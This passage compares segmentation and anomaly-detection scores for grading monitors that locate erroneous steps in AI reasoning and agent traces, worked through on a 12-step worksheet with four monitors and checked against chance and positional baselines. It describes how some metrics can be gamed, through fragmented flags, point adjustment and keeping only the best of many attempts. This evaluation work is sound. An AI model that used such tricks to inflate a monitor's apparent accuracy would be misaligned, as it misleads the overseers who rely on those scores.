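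The methods apply to a trace if every change between right and wrong steps counts as a boundary. On the worksheet, where steps 5 to 8 and step 11 are wrong, the reference boundaries come after steps 4, 8, 10 and 11. The monitors' flags give these boundaries:

- A: after steps 4 and 5
- B: after steps 5, 8, 10 and 11
- C: after steps 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11
- D: none, because all twelve steps have the same label.

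The first widely used measure was Pk, from Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty. It takes pairs of units k apart and asks whether both units are in the same segment. Alemi and Ginsparg (2015), in *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings*, write it as

Pk = 1/(N − k) × sum over i of [same_monitor(i, i + k) ≠ same_reference(i, i + k)]

Here N is the number of units, "same" is 1 if the two units are in one segment and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 if the monitor and the reference disagree. Pk is a penalty, so lower is better. The usual k is half the average length of a reference segment. A slightly misplaced boundary causes disagreement on only a few pairs, whereas one far from any true boundary causes disagreement on as many as k pairs, and the missed true boundary adds up to k more.

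*Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (Fournier and Inkpen, 2012) lists the faults that Pevzner and Hearst found in Pk. Pk penalizes missed boundaries more than false ones, can overlook a false boundary near a true one, is sensitive to variation in segment length, and still penalizes near misses too heavily.

Alemi and Ginsparg state the first fault the other way round, saying that the metric penalises false boundaries more than missed ones. The formula supports Fournier and Inkpen's version, in which missed boundaries are penalised more. A missed boundary adds k wrong pairs if no other boundary is within k units. True boundaries are usually that far apart, since k is only half the average segment length. A false boundary also adds k wrong pairs if it is far from any true one, but only d if it is d units from a true one and d is less than k.

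### Counting boundaries with WindowDiff

Pevzner and Hearst's replacement, WindowDiff, counts the boundaries in each window instead of asking whether there is at least one:

WindowDiff = 1/(N − k) × sum over i of [b_monitor(i, i + k) ≠ b_reference(i, i + k)]

where b is the number of boundaries between units i and i + k. An extra boundary next to a true one now makes the counts differ, so it no longer escapes the penalty.

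The worksheet's five segments average 2.4 steps. Half of that is 1.2, which rounds to a window of 1. Each window then contains only one possible boundary, so a misplaced boundary counts as one miss and one false alarm, with no credit for being close. The penalties are 4/11 for A and D and 2/11 for B and C. Alemi and Ginsparg's version of the rule subtracts 1 from the window size, which here would leave a window of 0 and compare every step with itself.

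A window size of 2 gives ten windows, from steps 1–3 to steps 10–12. B places a boundary after step 5 that should come after step 4. B is penalized in two windows: steps 3–5, where only the reference has a boundary, and steps 5–7, where only B has one. B is not penalized in steps 4–6 because both have one boundary there. B's total is 2/10 = 0.2.

C finds all four true boundaries, but its failure to flag step 7 adds two false ones, after steps 6 and 7. These make the boundary counts differ in three windows, for a penalty of 0.3. Under Pk with the same k, C would get 0.2 and tie with B, because Pk checks only whether a window contains any boundary. In steps 7–9, both C and the reference have at least one, so Pk doesn't penalize C for having two.

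A and D both get 0.6. A's flag on step 5 creates a correct boundary before the step, where D has none, and a false boundary immediately after it. With the correct boundary, A avoids a penalty in steps 3–5, but the false one adds a penalty in steps 5–7. Both monitors miss everything after that.

**WindowDiff works better on a longer trace.** Suppose a trace has 100 steps and only step 50 is wrong. The three segments average 33.3 steps, so the usual window is 17, and there are 83 windows. A monitor that flags step 51 gets a penalty of 4/83 = 0.048. One that flags nothing gets 18/83 = 0.217, and one that flags step 80 gets 36/83 = 0.434. This order seems sensible, since the near miss scores best and the distant false alarm scores worst. A single flag scores better than no flag if it is up to seven steps away, the same at eight, and worse beyond that. Exact matching would give all three monitors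 zero credit.

The graded credit depends heavily on the window size, which depends on the length of the segments. If the evaluator raises the window size k from 2 to 3 on the worksheet, C's penalty rises from 0.3 to 0.444, while B's rises only from 0.2 to 0.222. Fournier and Inkpen added false boundaries to a text of 100 units, using a window of 25. WindowDiff reached its maximum penalty at seven false boundaries, so adding dozens more did not increase it.

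Boundaries near the ends of a text also count for less, because fewer windows contain them. On the worksheet, with a window of 2, the boundary after step 8 is in two windows, but the one after step 11 is only in the last. Adding k empty units at each end fixes this. The penalties then become 0.5 for A, 0.143 for B, 0.214 for C and 0.5 for D, which leaves their order unchanged. WindowDiff treats misses and false alarms more equally than Pk does, but Fournier and Inkpen note that it in effect penalizes misses slightly less than false alarms.

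A metric's tendency to favour methods that report nothing may be the most serious problem for anyone scoring monitors. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used WindowDiff to evaluate methods for finding where a document switches between human and AI writing. Averaged over five collections of documents, the paper's basic method had a lower penalty than an earlier method (0.336 against 0.407), but also a lower F1 on the boundaries themselves (0.129 against 0.287). In four of the five collections, the basic method reported no boundary in between 82% and 95% of documents.

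On one of those collections, CoAuthor, which records people writing with an AI's suggestions, the best method had a WindowDiff of 0.4869, while a rule that never reports a boundary had 0.4893. Tian and colleagues report these results and warn against reading a lower WindowDiff as better recovery of boundaries. A monitor that rarely flags anything could also score better than it deserves on traces where errors are few and short.

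**Measuring the window in time.** *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval* (Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues, 2024) adapted WindowDiff to text whose units differ in size. The paper divided transcripts of tutoring lessons by the math problem under discussion. Because a line can be a single word or a long explanation, it set the window to half the average segment's duration, not half its line count. For traces, the window could be measured in tokens. The way a trace is divided into steps would still have some effect on the score, because one window starts at each step, so a passage cut into many short steps contributes more windows than an equally long passage cut into a few.

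### Scoring by edits

Fournier and Inkpen dropped the sliding window. Their segmentation similarity, S, depends on how many edits turn one set of boundaries into the other. Adding or removing a boundary costs 1. Moving a boundary to the next possible place also costs 1, whereas removing it and adding it back there would cost 2. With N units there are N − 1 possible boundaries, and if the cheapest set of edits costs d,

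S = (N − 1 − d) / (N − 1)

S is a similarity, so higher is better. The worksheet has 11 possible boundaries. B needs one move, which gives 10/11 = 0.909. C needs two removals, which gives 9/11 = 0.818. A needs one removal and three additions, and D needs four additions, so both get 7/11 = 0.636.

The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a near miss, but the decision is explicit. By default, only adjacent places qualify. Fournier and Inkpen also describe a version that allows longer moves, with a penalty that rises from 1 towards 2 as the move gets longer, and another that doesn't penalize near misses. Misses and false alarms always get the same penalty.

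S is also symmetric, so neither segmentation has to be treated as correct. Fournier and Inkpen use this symmetry to avoid relying on a single reference. They propose computing the agreement among several human annotators, then adding the automatic system as another annotator and seeing whether agreement falls. For uncertain error labels, this would mean checking whether a monitor's labels differ from the experts' labels more than the experts' labels differ from one another. This is probably fairer than checking whether the monitor matches one expert.

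They tried the agreement measure on 20 chapters of the novel *The Moonstone*, which small groups of annotators had divided by topic. It counted 1,039 full misses and 212 near misses. Only about one disagreement in six was therefore between adjacent places, even in the field that developed these measures. With a wider definition of a near miss, the share would have been higher.

The main weakness of S is that it gives credit for every place where neither segmentation has a boundary, which is most places. Fournier and Inkpen simulated texts of 1,000 segments averaging 25 units each. When each boundary had a 50% chance of being missed, the average S was still 0.98, which leaves very little room to distinguish good systems from bad ones. Fournier and Inkpen present the simulation as evidence of stability, since S hardly changed when segment lengths varied more.

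Fournier's later measure, boundary similarity (2013), addresses this by ignoring the empty places. With only one kind of boundary, the formula is

boundary similarity = 1 − (m + w × t) / (m + t + c)

where m is the number of boundaries that appear in only one segmentation and have no near partner in the other, t is the number of near misses, c is the number of exact matches, and w is the cost of a near miss.

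B has three exact matches and one near miss, so its score is 1 − w/4. If a near miss counts as half a full miss, that is 0.875. C has four exact matches and two false boundaries, so its score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.667. B scores higher than C even if a near miss counts as a full miss, which would give B 0.75. A matches one boundary, the one after step 4, and gets 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. D matches none and gets 0.

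Boundary similarity is still rarely used. Among the works published since 2020 that Ghinassi and colleagues examined, 15 used Pk, 11 used F1, 5 used WindowDiff and 3 used boundary similarity. They recommend supplementing or replacing Pk, whose faults are well known, with newer measures such as boundary similarity.

Both edit-based scores give odd results when the label is a single step, as it is in most benchmarks of first or decisive errors. In the 100-step trace, where step 50 is wrong, the reference label has boundaries after steps 49 and 50. A prediction that flags step 51 has boundaries after steps 50 and 51. The boundary after step 50 counts as an exact match, although it marks the end of the error in the reference and the start of the flag in the prediction. The other two boundaries, after steps 49 and 51, are two places apart, which is too far for a near miss under the default rule.

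S is therefore 97/99 = 0.980, the same as for a monitor that flags nothing. S was designed to give partial credit for near misses, but it gives none here. Boundary similarity is 1/3 for the flag and 0 for no flag, but the credit comes entirely from the accidental match. Allowing longer moves would help S, though reporting the distance is simpler when there is a single labelled step.

### What the boundaries leave out

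The table lists the scores for the worksheet. Pk and WindowDiff are penalties, while the last two rows are similarities. The last row counts a near miss as half an error.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pk, window of 2 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| WindowDiff, window of 1 | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.364 |
| WindowDiff, window of 2 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| WindowDiff, window of 3 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.778 |
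| Segmentation similarity | 0.636 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.636 |
| Boundary similarity | 0.200 | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.000 |

F1 and step accuracy gave B and C the same score. WindowDiff with a window of 2 or 3 and both edit-based scores separate them, but they all rank B, the monitor that missed the first error, above C. B's late start only moves one boundary by one step, whereas C's gap at step 7 adds two false boundaries. A reviewer who wants to see where the trouble in part (a) begins and ends may well find B's single block of flags more convenient. A trainer who restarts from the earliest flag would want C ranked above B.

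The scores for A and D are harder to defend. A named the first error and raised no false alarm, while D flagged all twelve steps. WindowDiff and segmentation similarity give them the same score, and Pk scores A only slightly better. Boundary similarity separates them more, but it still gives A just 0.2. A monitor that flagged nothing would, like D, have no boundaries, so it would get the same score as D in every row.

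This happens because a topic boundary marks only a change of subject, not which side is good or bad. These scores therefore ignore which steps the monitor called wrong, and a monitor that got every label backwards would have perfect boundaries. The scores also give the end of an error as much weight as its start. On the worksheet, A loses as much for stopping after step 5 as it gains for starting there, although a trainer who discards everything from the first flag onward doesn't need to know where the error ends.

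## Scoring runs of flagged steps as single errors

Scores that count steps give a long error more weight than a short one. Suppose a 100-step trace contains one unbroken run of 20 wrong steps and four isolated wrong steps. Counting the run as one error, a monitor that flags only the run misses four of the five errors but gets an F1 of 0.909, while one that flags only the four isolated steps gets 0.286. The same problem occurs in the worksheet, where part (a) accounts for four of the five labelled steps. A monitor that flagged steps 5 to 8 and missed the mistake in part (c) would get 0.889, the same as B and C, which flag something in both parts.

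Counting steps also hides how the flags are arranged. If a monitor flags 18 steps of the 20-step run, its recall for that run is 90% whether the two missed steps come at the end or split the flags into three pieces. Reporting one error in several pieces is called over-segmentation, and a developer could mistake the three pieces for three separate problems.

### Actions in videos

Researchers who divide videos into actions, such as taking a cup, pouring coffee and stirring, have dealt with both problems. Their simplest score is the share of frames with the right action label. Ding, Sener and Yao (2022) explain in *Temporal Action Segmentation* that long and frequent actions can dominate this score. In one collection of breakfast videos, frames of frying a pancake outnumber frames of taking butter by 639 to 1. The score can also be high when the predicted actions are badly fragmented.

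The edit score ignores how long each segment lasts. It reduces the prediction and the reference to ordered lists of segment labels and counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other. If that takes e changes and the longer list has n segments,

edit score = 100 × (1 − e / n)

The reference list for the worksheet is right, wrong, right, wrong, right. B's flags produce the same list, so B scores 100 despite missing step 5. C's gap at step 7 adds two segments, for a total of seven, so C scores 100 × (1 − 2/7) = 71.4. A's list is right, wrong, right, which is two segments short of the reference, so A scores 60. D's list is just one segment, wrong, and scores 20. A monitor that flagged nothing would also score 20.

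The edit score works better for videos than for error flags. A video has many kinds of action, so their order carries information. With only two labels, right and wrong segments must alternate, so the score depends only on the number of segments and the label of the first one. A monitor that flagged steps 2 and 9 of the worksheet would score 100, although neither step contains an error.

Lea, Flynn and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Convolutional Networks for Action Segmentation and Detection*, proposed a segmental F1 that takes position into account. They designed it to penalize over-segmentation, to depend on the number of actions rather than their length, and to forgive small shifts in time, because these may only reflect differences between annotators. Van Amsterdam, Clarkson and Stoyanov (2021), in *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery*, note that even a single annotator finds it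 hard to place boundaries consistently in robotic surgery, where one gesture flows into the next.

Applied to error segments, the procedure is:

1. Join neighbouring wrong steps into labelled segments and neighbouring flags into flagged segments.
2. For each flagged segment, find the labelled segment with which it has the highest IoU.
3. Count a hit if the IoU reaches a threshold and no other flagged segment has already matched that labelled segment. Otherwise, count a false alarm.
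4. Count every unmatched labelled segment as a miss.
5. Compute F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

With an IoU threshold of 0.5, B gets a perfect score. Its flags on steps 6 to 8 have an IoU of 0.75 with the error in part (a), and its flag on step 11 matches exactly. C scores 0.8. Of its three flagged segments, steps 5 and 6 have an IoU of exactly 0.5 and step 11 matches exactly, but step 8 has an IoU of 0.25 and counts as a false alarm. A and D score 0 because A's flag covers only a quarter of the error in part (a), and D's single 12-step segment has an IoU of 4/12 with that error.

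Lea and colleagues also score the segments of all other actions. If the evaluator includes the segments of right steps, the scores become 0.25 for A, 1 for B, 0.833 for C and 0 for D.

The score is sensitive to the threshold. Lea and colleagues write that a match needs an IoU strictly above the threshold. Under that rule, C's flags on steps 5 and 6 no longer match, and C's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. At a threshold of 0.1, which is also common, A and D both rise to 0.667 because each matches one of the two errors.

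How large a shift the score forgives depends on the length of the error. If a flagged segment has the same length L as the error but starts s steps late,

IoU = (L − s) / (L + s)

This is at least 0.5 when s is at most a third of L. A prediction can therefore be up to four steps late for a 12-step error, but it can't be late for a single-step error. On benchmarks that label one step per trace, a flag on the step after the labeled one gets no credit.

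A practical advantage of segmental F1 is that it needs no confidence value for each segment. Mean average precision, an older detection score, does need one, and Lea and colleagues found that the score was very sensitive to how that value was computed. On a set of shopping videos, one system's score rose from 50.9 to 69.8 when its confidence in a segment was the maximum frame score instead of the mean. PRMs would raise the same difficulty, since they score steps rather than segments.

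### Partial credit for part of an error

A segment either matches or doesn't under segmental F1. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, give partial credit instead. They were evaluating systems that look for anomalies in measurements over time, such as sensor readings from a failing machine. Their range-based recall considers four things about each anomaly:

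- existence, or whether the system flagged any of it
- size, or how much of it the system flagged
- position, or which part the system flagged
- cardinality, or how many separate flagged segments overlap it.

For one error segment in a trace, the formula is

recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × fragment factor × share flagged

Existence is 1 if the monitor flagged at least one step of the error and 0 otherwise. The evaluator chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much a single hit counts. The share flagged can weight some positions more than others. The fragment factor is 1 if at most one flagged segment overlaps the error, and typically 1/k if k segments do. Recall for the whole trace is the average over its error segments. Precision is calculated the same way for each flagged segment, but without the existence term.

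The table uses no existence reward, equal weights for all positions, and 1/k as the fragment factor.

| Monitor | Recall, part (a) | Recall, part (c) | Average recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| B | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| C | 0.375 | 1.000 | 0.688 | 1.000 | 0.815 |
| D | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.208 | 0.345 |

Like B, C flags three of the four wrong steps in part (a), but it flags them in two pieces, so the fragment penalty halves its recall there. D's one flagged segment overlaps two errors, so the same penalty halves D's precision. Without the penalty, B and C tie at 0.933 and D rises to 0.588.

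The existence reward raises the score of a monitor that finds an error but flags only a small part of it. Setting α to 0.5 increases A's F1 from 0.222 to 0.476 and leaves D's unchanged.

A trainer who restarts from the earliest flag cares most about the start of an error. Tatbul and colleagues offer a front-end bias for cases where an early response matters. On part (a), it gives steps 5 to 8 the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. C then flags 80% of the weight and B flags 60%, but the fragment penalty cuts C's 80% to 40%, so B still has the higher F1, 0.889 to 0.824. C scores higher, at 0.947, only if the evaluator drops the penalty. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether a late start is worse than a gap.

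In a trace, a gap may not be the kind of mistake the penalty is meant for. If step 7 is valid algebra based on a false premise, C may have left it unflagged because C uses a different rule for inherited errors. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), a review of 20 scores for anomaly detection, found no other score in that field with a fragment penalty. It also points out that scores with many settings make results from different papers hard to compare.

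### One hit for a whole segment

Anomaly researchers have more often used a simpler rule, point adjustment. It comes from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a paper on detecting anomalies in measurements such as page views and the number of users online. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous segment, the evaluator counts the whole segment as flagged and then computes the ordinary F1. The rationale is that an operator who receives an alert will look at the surrounding data and find the rest of the anomaly.

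The rule raises A's F1 on the worksheet from 0.333 to 0.889, because the flag on step 5 also counts for steps 6, 7 and 8. B and C rise to 1, and D stays at 0.588. A's new score seems reasonable for a developer who will read on from step 5. But a monitor that flagged only step 8, the last consequence of the mistake, would also get 0.889, and its user would have to work backwards to find the cause.

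Adjustment also penalizes false alarms too little. If a monitor flagged steps 5 and 10, half its flags would be wrong, yet its adjusted precision would be 4/5 because the correct flag counts four times. In an example from Sørbø and Ruocco, a detector raises two short alerts, only one inside a long anomaly, and adjustment raises its F1 from 0.17 to 0.95.

Even random flags score well if errors are long enough. Suppose a 1,000-step trace contains one 100-step error, and a monitor flags each step at random with a probability of 2%. It has an 87% chance of flagging at least one step of the error. In a typical case, it makes 2 correct flags and 18 false ones, and adjustment raises its F1 from 0.033 to 0.917. If the error were only four steps long, that chance would fall to about 8%.

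*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed that random anomaly scores could match the best published methods after adjustment. Many reported advances in the field had relied on this rule. Sørbø and Ruocco note that the anomalies in the original paper by Xu and colleagues were very short compared with those in some datasets where others later applied the rule. Random hits would pose little risk to a benchmark with six-step solutions, but they could inflate scores on one that labels every inherited error in a long agent run.

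Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **A minimum share.** Kim and colleagues adjust a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K at 20, A keeps its 0.889 on the worksheet, but with K at 50 it falls back to 0.333. In simulations by Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, this rule cut the F1 of random scores from about 0.90 to 0.28 with K at 20 and 0.18 with K at 50.
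- **A deadline.** The detector must flag one of the first k steps of a segment, or the whole segment counts as missed. With k = 1, C scores 1, A 0.889, D 0.588 and B 0.333. This would suit a trainer who restarts from the earliest flag, except that D, which always flags step 1, beats B.
- **One event per segment.** *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark for industrial use, counts each anomalous segment once, whatever its length.

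The composite F-score, which Sørbø and Ruocco recommend when a single alert during an anomaly is enough, also counts each segment once for recall, but it computes precision from individual steps, so every false flag lowers the score. A scores 0.667, B and C score 1, and D scores 0.588. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) shows with a small example that the composite F-score ignores fragmentation. Computing precision from segments too would be a mistake, because D's one flagged segment overlaps an error and D would get a perfect score.

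### Distance compared with chance

Range-based F1 and point adjustment give no credit to a flag that falls just outside an error. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, designed the affiliation metrics to reward closeness while still counting each anomaly once. *AnomSeer* (2026) uses them to evaluate language models that look for anomalies in time series. For a trace, the calculation goes as follows:

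1. Assign every step to the nearest labelled error, which divides the trace into zones. On the worksheet, steps 1 to 9 belong to the error in part (a) and steps 10 to 12 to the error in part (c).
2. For precision, measure how far each flagged step is from the error in its zone. For recall, measure how far each wrong step is from the nearest flag in the zone.
3. Replace each distance with the probability that a random point in the zone would be at least that far away. A distance of zero becomes 1.
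4. Average these values within each zone, then across zones. A zone without flags counts as 0 for recall and is left out of precision.

A precision of about 0.5 means that the flags locate the error no better than a random guess. If a monitor flags an entire zone and the error takes up a share p of it,

precision = 1/2 + p²/2

For D, p is 4/9 in the first zone and 1/3 in the second, so its precision averages 0.577. Its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.732. A has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.778 in the first zone and 0 in the second, which gives an F1 of 0.560. The affiliation F1 therefore ranks the monitor that flags everything above the one that correctly identifies the first error. Reporting precision separately would show this problem, which is not visible from F1 alone.

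B gets 0.993 and C gets 0.997. C is slightly ahead because its missing step lies between two flags, whereas B's has a flag on only one side. (These figures treat each step as an interval of length 1, since Huet and colleagues define the metrics for continuous time.)

In a 100-step trace where only step 50 is wrong, a flag on step 51 gets an affiliation F1 of 0.985, one on step 60 gets 0.805, and one on step 80 gets 0.405. But the score also depends on the size of the zone. In a 1,000-step trace with the error in the middle, a flag ten steps late would get 0.98. Another error nearby would shrink the zone and lower the score for the same miss.

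### Which scores can be gamed

Huet and colleagues also showed how to exploit range-based precision and recall. Their adversary locates one easy-to-find anomaly and flags alternate points within it, which produces many short segments with perfect precision. It then flags everything outside that anomaly, which gives full recall on the remaining anomalies. The few huge, imprecise segments this adds barely affect the average precision because each counts as one segment among many.

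The same trick would work on a trace. Take the 100-step trace with a 20-step error and four isolated ones, and put the long error at steps 41 to 60, with two isolated errors on each side. A monitor flags nine separate steps inside the long error and every step before and after it. Its ordinary F1 is 0.230, but its range-based F1 is 0.857 without a fragment penalty. The 1/k penalty lowers this only to 0.816, because it reduces recall on one of the five errors, and the nine flagged steps inside the long error still count as perfect segments in the precision average. The monitor's segmental F1 with a threshold of 0.5 is zero.

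On real data, the adversary scored far higher than the real detectors on range-based F1. For New York taxi passenger numbers, it scored 0.86, while the best of three real detectors scored 0.35. For a water-treatment plant, the scores were 0.99 and 0.46. The affiliation F1 put the best real detector ahead at the plant, 0.83 to 0.69, but not on the taxi data, where the adversary scored 0.70 and the best real detectors 0.67. The adversary's precision was 0.54, close to a random guess, but so was the precision of those detectors.

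Lyu tested the scores on detectors that had no information about the anomalies, using 250 series with one anomaly each. A single random attempt had a median affiliation F1 of 0.68 and a median range-based F1 of 0.009. Lyu then checked how often random attempts reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. For affiliation F1, one attempt reached that level on 11% of the series, the best of three attempts on about a quarter, and the best of 41 on 98%. For range-based F1, one attempt reached it on 1% of the series and the best of 41 on 6%.

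These results don't contradict those of Huet and colleagues. Range-based F1 is easy to raise by deliberately arranging flags into many segments, but hard to raise by luck. Affiliation F1 has the opposite weakness, because random flags already score so high that a little luck is enough to produce a good result. Evaluators who try many prompts for a monitor and publish only the best result are more exposed to this weakness of affiliation F1, even if they don't intend to cheat.

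### Four wrong steps, one mistake

One good reason to score the error in part (a) as a unit is that a developer who corrects step 5 and reruns the rest has one mistake to fix, not four. Counting segments gives that mistake the same weight as the unrelated one in part (c), so a monitor can't make up for missing the error in part (c) by flagging more consequences of step 5.

Most of these scores require the monitor to flag much of the segment. This makes sense for videos, where a prediction that covers a quarter of an action has missed most of it. But in a trace, the first quarter of the segment may be all the developer needs. A identifies the step that needs fixing and gets a segmental F1 of 0, while B misses that step and gets 1. Full coverage still matters to a trainer who penalizes individual steps, or to a reviewer who wants to know which results to discard.

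A segment of wrong steps also isn't always a single mistake. Suppose step 10 reused the false result from part (a). Steps 10 and 11 would then form one segment despite being wrong for unrelated reasons, and step 5, which caused the error in step 10, would be in a different segment. Video actions don't have this problem, because annotators give different actions different labels.

One remedy is to collapse each chain of inherited errors to its origin, which leaves {5, 11} as the labelled steps. The table shows how the scores change under the same settings as before.

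| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit score | 60 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 71.4 → 71.4 | 20 → 20 |
| Segmental F1, IoU of 0.5 or above | 0 → 0.667 | 1 → 0.500 | 0.800 → 0.800 | 0 → 0 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.222 → 0.667 | 0.933 → 0.500 | 0.815 → 0.667 | 0.345 → 0.154 |
| F1 after point adjustment | 0.889 → 0.667 | 1 → 0.333 | 1 → 0.667 | 0.588 → 0.286 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.560 → 0.667 | 0.993 → 0.737 | 0.997 → 0.834 | 0.732 → 0.681 |

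A now beats B on three of the five scores, and C comes first or ties for first on all but the edit score. The edit score doesn't change, because the labels still alternate in the same order. D still scores slightly higher than A on affiliation F1.

Collapsing the labels overcorrects by counting B's flags on steps 6 to 8 as false alarms, just like flags on steps 1 to 3, even though steps 6 to 8 contain false results. Leaving inherited errors out of the scoring would avoid this, because flags on them would not affect the score. The ordinary F1 would then be 1 for C, 0.667 for A and B, and 0.364 for D. A and B tie because each finds the origin of one mistake and misses the other.

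This seems the fairest option for debugging, but it requires more work from annotators, who would have to record which wrong steps introduce a mistake and which only inherit one. A plain list of wrong steps, such as {5, 6, 7, 8, 11}, doesn't contain that information.

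## Comparing a score with guessing, position and surface cues

Random flags did well on some of the segment scores, and they earn something under exact matching too. If a trace has n steps and one of them is labelled, a monitor that names a step at random is right with probability 1/n. With a tolerance window of k steps on either side of the label, the probability is

chance = (number of steps within k of the label) / n

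In a trace of n steps, a random guess has at most a (2k + 1)/n chance of landing within k steps of the labelled error, and the chance is lower when the label is near either end of the trace. The first error in the worksheet is step 5 of 12, so a random guess has an 8.3% chance of hitting it exactly, 25% of coming within one step and 75% of coming within four, the window Monitor D needs.

For a set of traces, the evaluator averages these probabilities. Dividing 1 by the average length gives the wrong answer. For one 5-step trace and one 20-step trace, it gives 8%, but the average chance of an exact hit is (0.2 + 0.05)/2 = 12.5%. Traces that a monitor leaves unflagged count as zero in the average, because the monitor can't be right on those by luck.

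The skill score rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect localization scores 1:

skill = (L − L_chance) / (1 − L_chance)

Here L is the monitor's accuracy and L_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. The formula has the same form as kappa. Suppose every trace is like the worksheet, and a monitor names the exact step in 40% of them and comes within one step in 50%. Its skill is (0.4 − 0.083)/0.917 = 0.345 for exact hits and (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.333 within one step. Allowing the one-step window raises its accuracy by ten points but slightly lowers its skill.

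Yeadon and colleagues ran this test on their eight physics monitors. Their chance rate is the score a monitor would get if it flagged the same traces but picked the step at random. Accepting answers within one step of the correct one raised the monitors' average accuracy by 0.111, from 0.261 to 0.372, but raised the chance rate by 0.136. Skill rose only from 0.199 to 0.201. The pattern was similar when the monitors could see the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the higher score within one step is no evidence that monitors are nearly right.

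Comparing the two gains slightly understates how well the monitors did, though, because a monitor that is often exactly right has fewer misses that the window could count as correct. The monitors flagged the wrong step in about 36% of the traces with an error. Roughly 31% of those wrong flags were next to the right step, compared with about 25% expected for random flags. Adjacent misses were somewhat more common than expected by chance, but most misses weren't adjacent.

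A rough calculation for FALAT, the four-stage method by Rafi and colleagues, gives a similar result. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, random guessing finds the exact step 4.2% of the time, according to Naagarajan and Streif, so it comes within one step no more than 12.6% of the time. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT's best scores on these runs were 25.9% for exact hits and 32.8% within one step, which give a skill of 0.23 and at least 0.23, respectively.

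### Rules that use only position

Random guessing is a common lower bound. The evaluation of *StepFinder* (2026), a model trained to find the step that caused a failure, uses it to show how many steps there are to search. But neither errors nor flags are spread evenly across a trace. Yeadon and colleagues note that their monitors flag early steps more often than late ones, so a chance rate based on guesses that favor early steps to the same degree would be harder to beat.

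A monitor might also do well just by learning where the labels tend to be. Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction for this, which needs only the labelled step numbers, the run lengths and the monitor's predictions:

1. Score three rules that never read the run. They always name the first step, the middle step or the last step. Also compute the accuracy of a random guess.
2. Split the runs at random into two halves. Use one half to choose the most accurate of the three rules, and the other to measure how accurate it is. Repeat this for many splits and take the average. Choosing and scoring the rule on the same runs would make it look slightly too good.
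3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the monitor's. The difference is the positional lift. Report an interval for it, and test it against the rule with a permutation test.
4. If there are several monitors or datasets, correct for the number of tests. With 30 comparisons, one or two would pass a 5% test by luck.

The permutation test estimates how often a lift this large would arise if the monitor and the rule were equally good. It randomly swaps their results on each run, many times over, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one in either direction. Only runs where one is right and the other wrong can affect the result. On the Magentic-One runs, for example, a simple text-based method found the right step in 17.2% of runs and the last-step rule in 12.1%. The five-point lift comes from three runs, all of which the method got right and the rule got wrong. Random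 swaps would make all three favor the same side a quarter of the time, so p = 0.25, and the lift could easily be luck.

The table gives the accuracy (%) of these rules on some of the data. The last column is for a rule that uses other runs to choose one step number, such as step 2, and then always names that step. The first three rows are customer-service runs from τ-bench.

| Data | Runs | Random guess | First, middle or last step | Best fixed step number |
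|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Llama-3.1-8B | 110 | 30.9 | 96.4 | – |
| Airline, Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 50.2 | 88.4 | – |
| Airline, Llama-3.1-70B | 39 | 13.8 | 66.6 | – |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 126 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 26.0 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| PROCESSBENCH, GSM8K | 207 | 20.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| PROCESSBENCH, MATH | 594 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| PROCESSBENCH, OlympiadBench | 661 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
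| PROCESSBENCH, Omni-MATH | 759 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 23.8 |

The rule of always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the τ-bench runs in the table. Most of the labels on these runs only mark where the agent gave up. Many runs are also very short. In 14 of the 34 airline runs by the smaller model, the agent took a single action, so every rule picks the right step. No monitor that Naagarajan and Streif tested beat the last-step rule on these runs. Their own method, which looks for steps where the agent's internal state is unlike that of successful runs, found 12% of the labelled steps in the retail runs.

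The monitors did not necessarily misread the traces. GPT-4o tended to pick an early step, which is reasonable for a model that hasn't been told the label marks where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this to another model, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger model's, but it still trailed the last-step rule on both.

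The full audit covers 14 datasets from five benchmarks and 30 comparisons between a method and a rule. Six of the 30 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and all six involved language models checking PROCESSBENCH solutions. On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B found the first error in 52.0% of flawed solutions, while the best positional rule found it in 19.3%. No comparison remained significant for the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran on agent traces.

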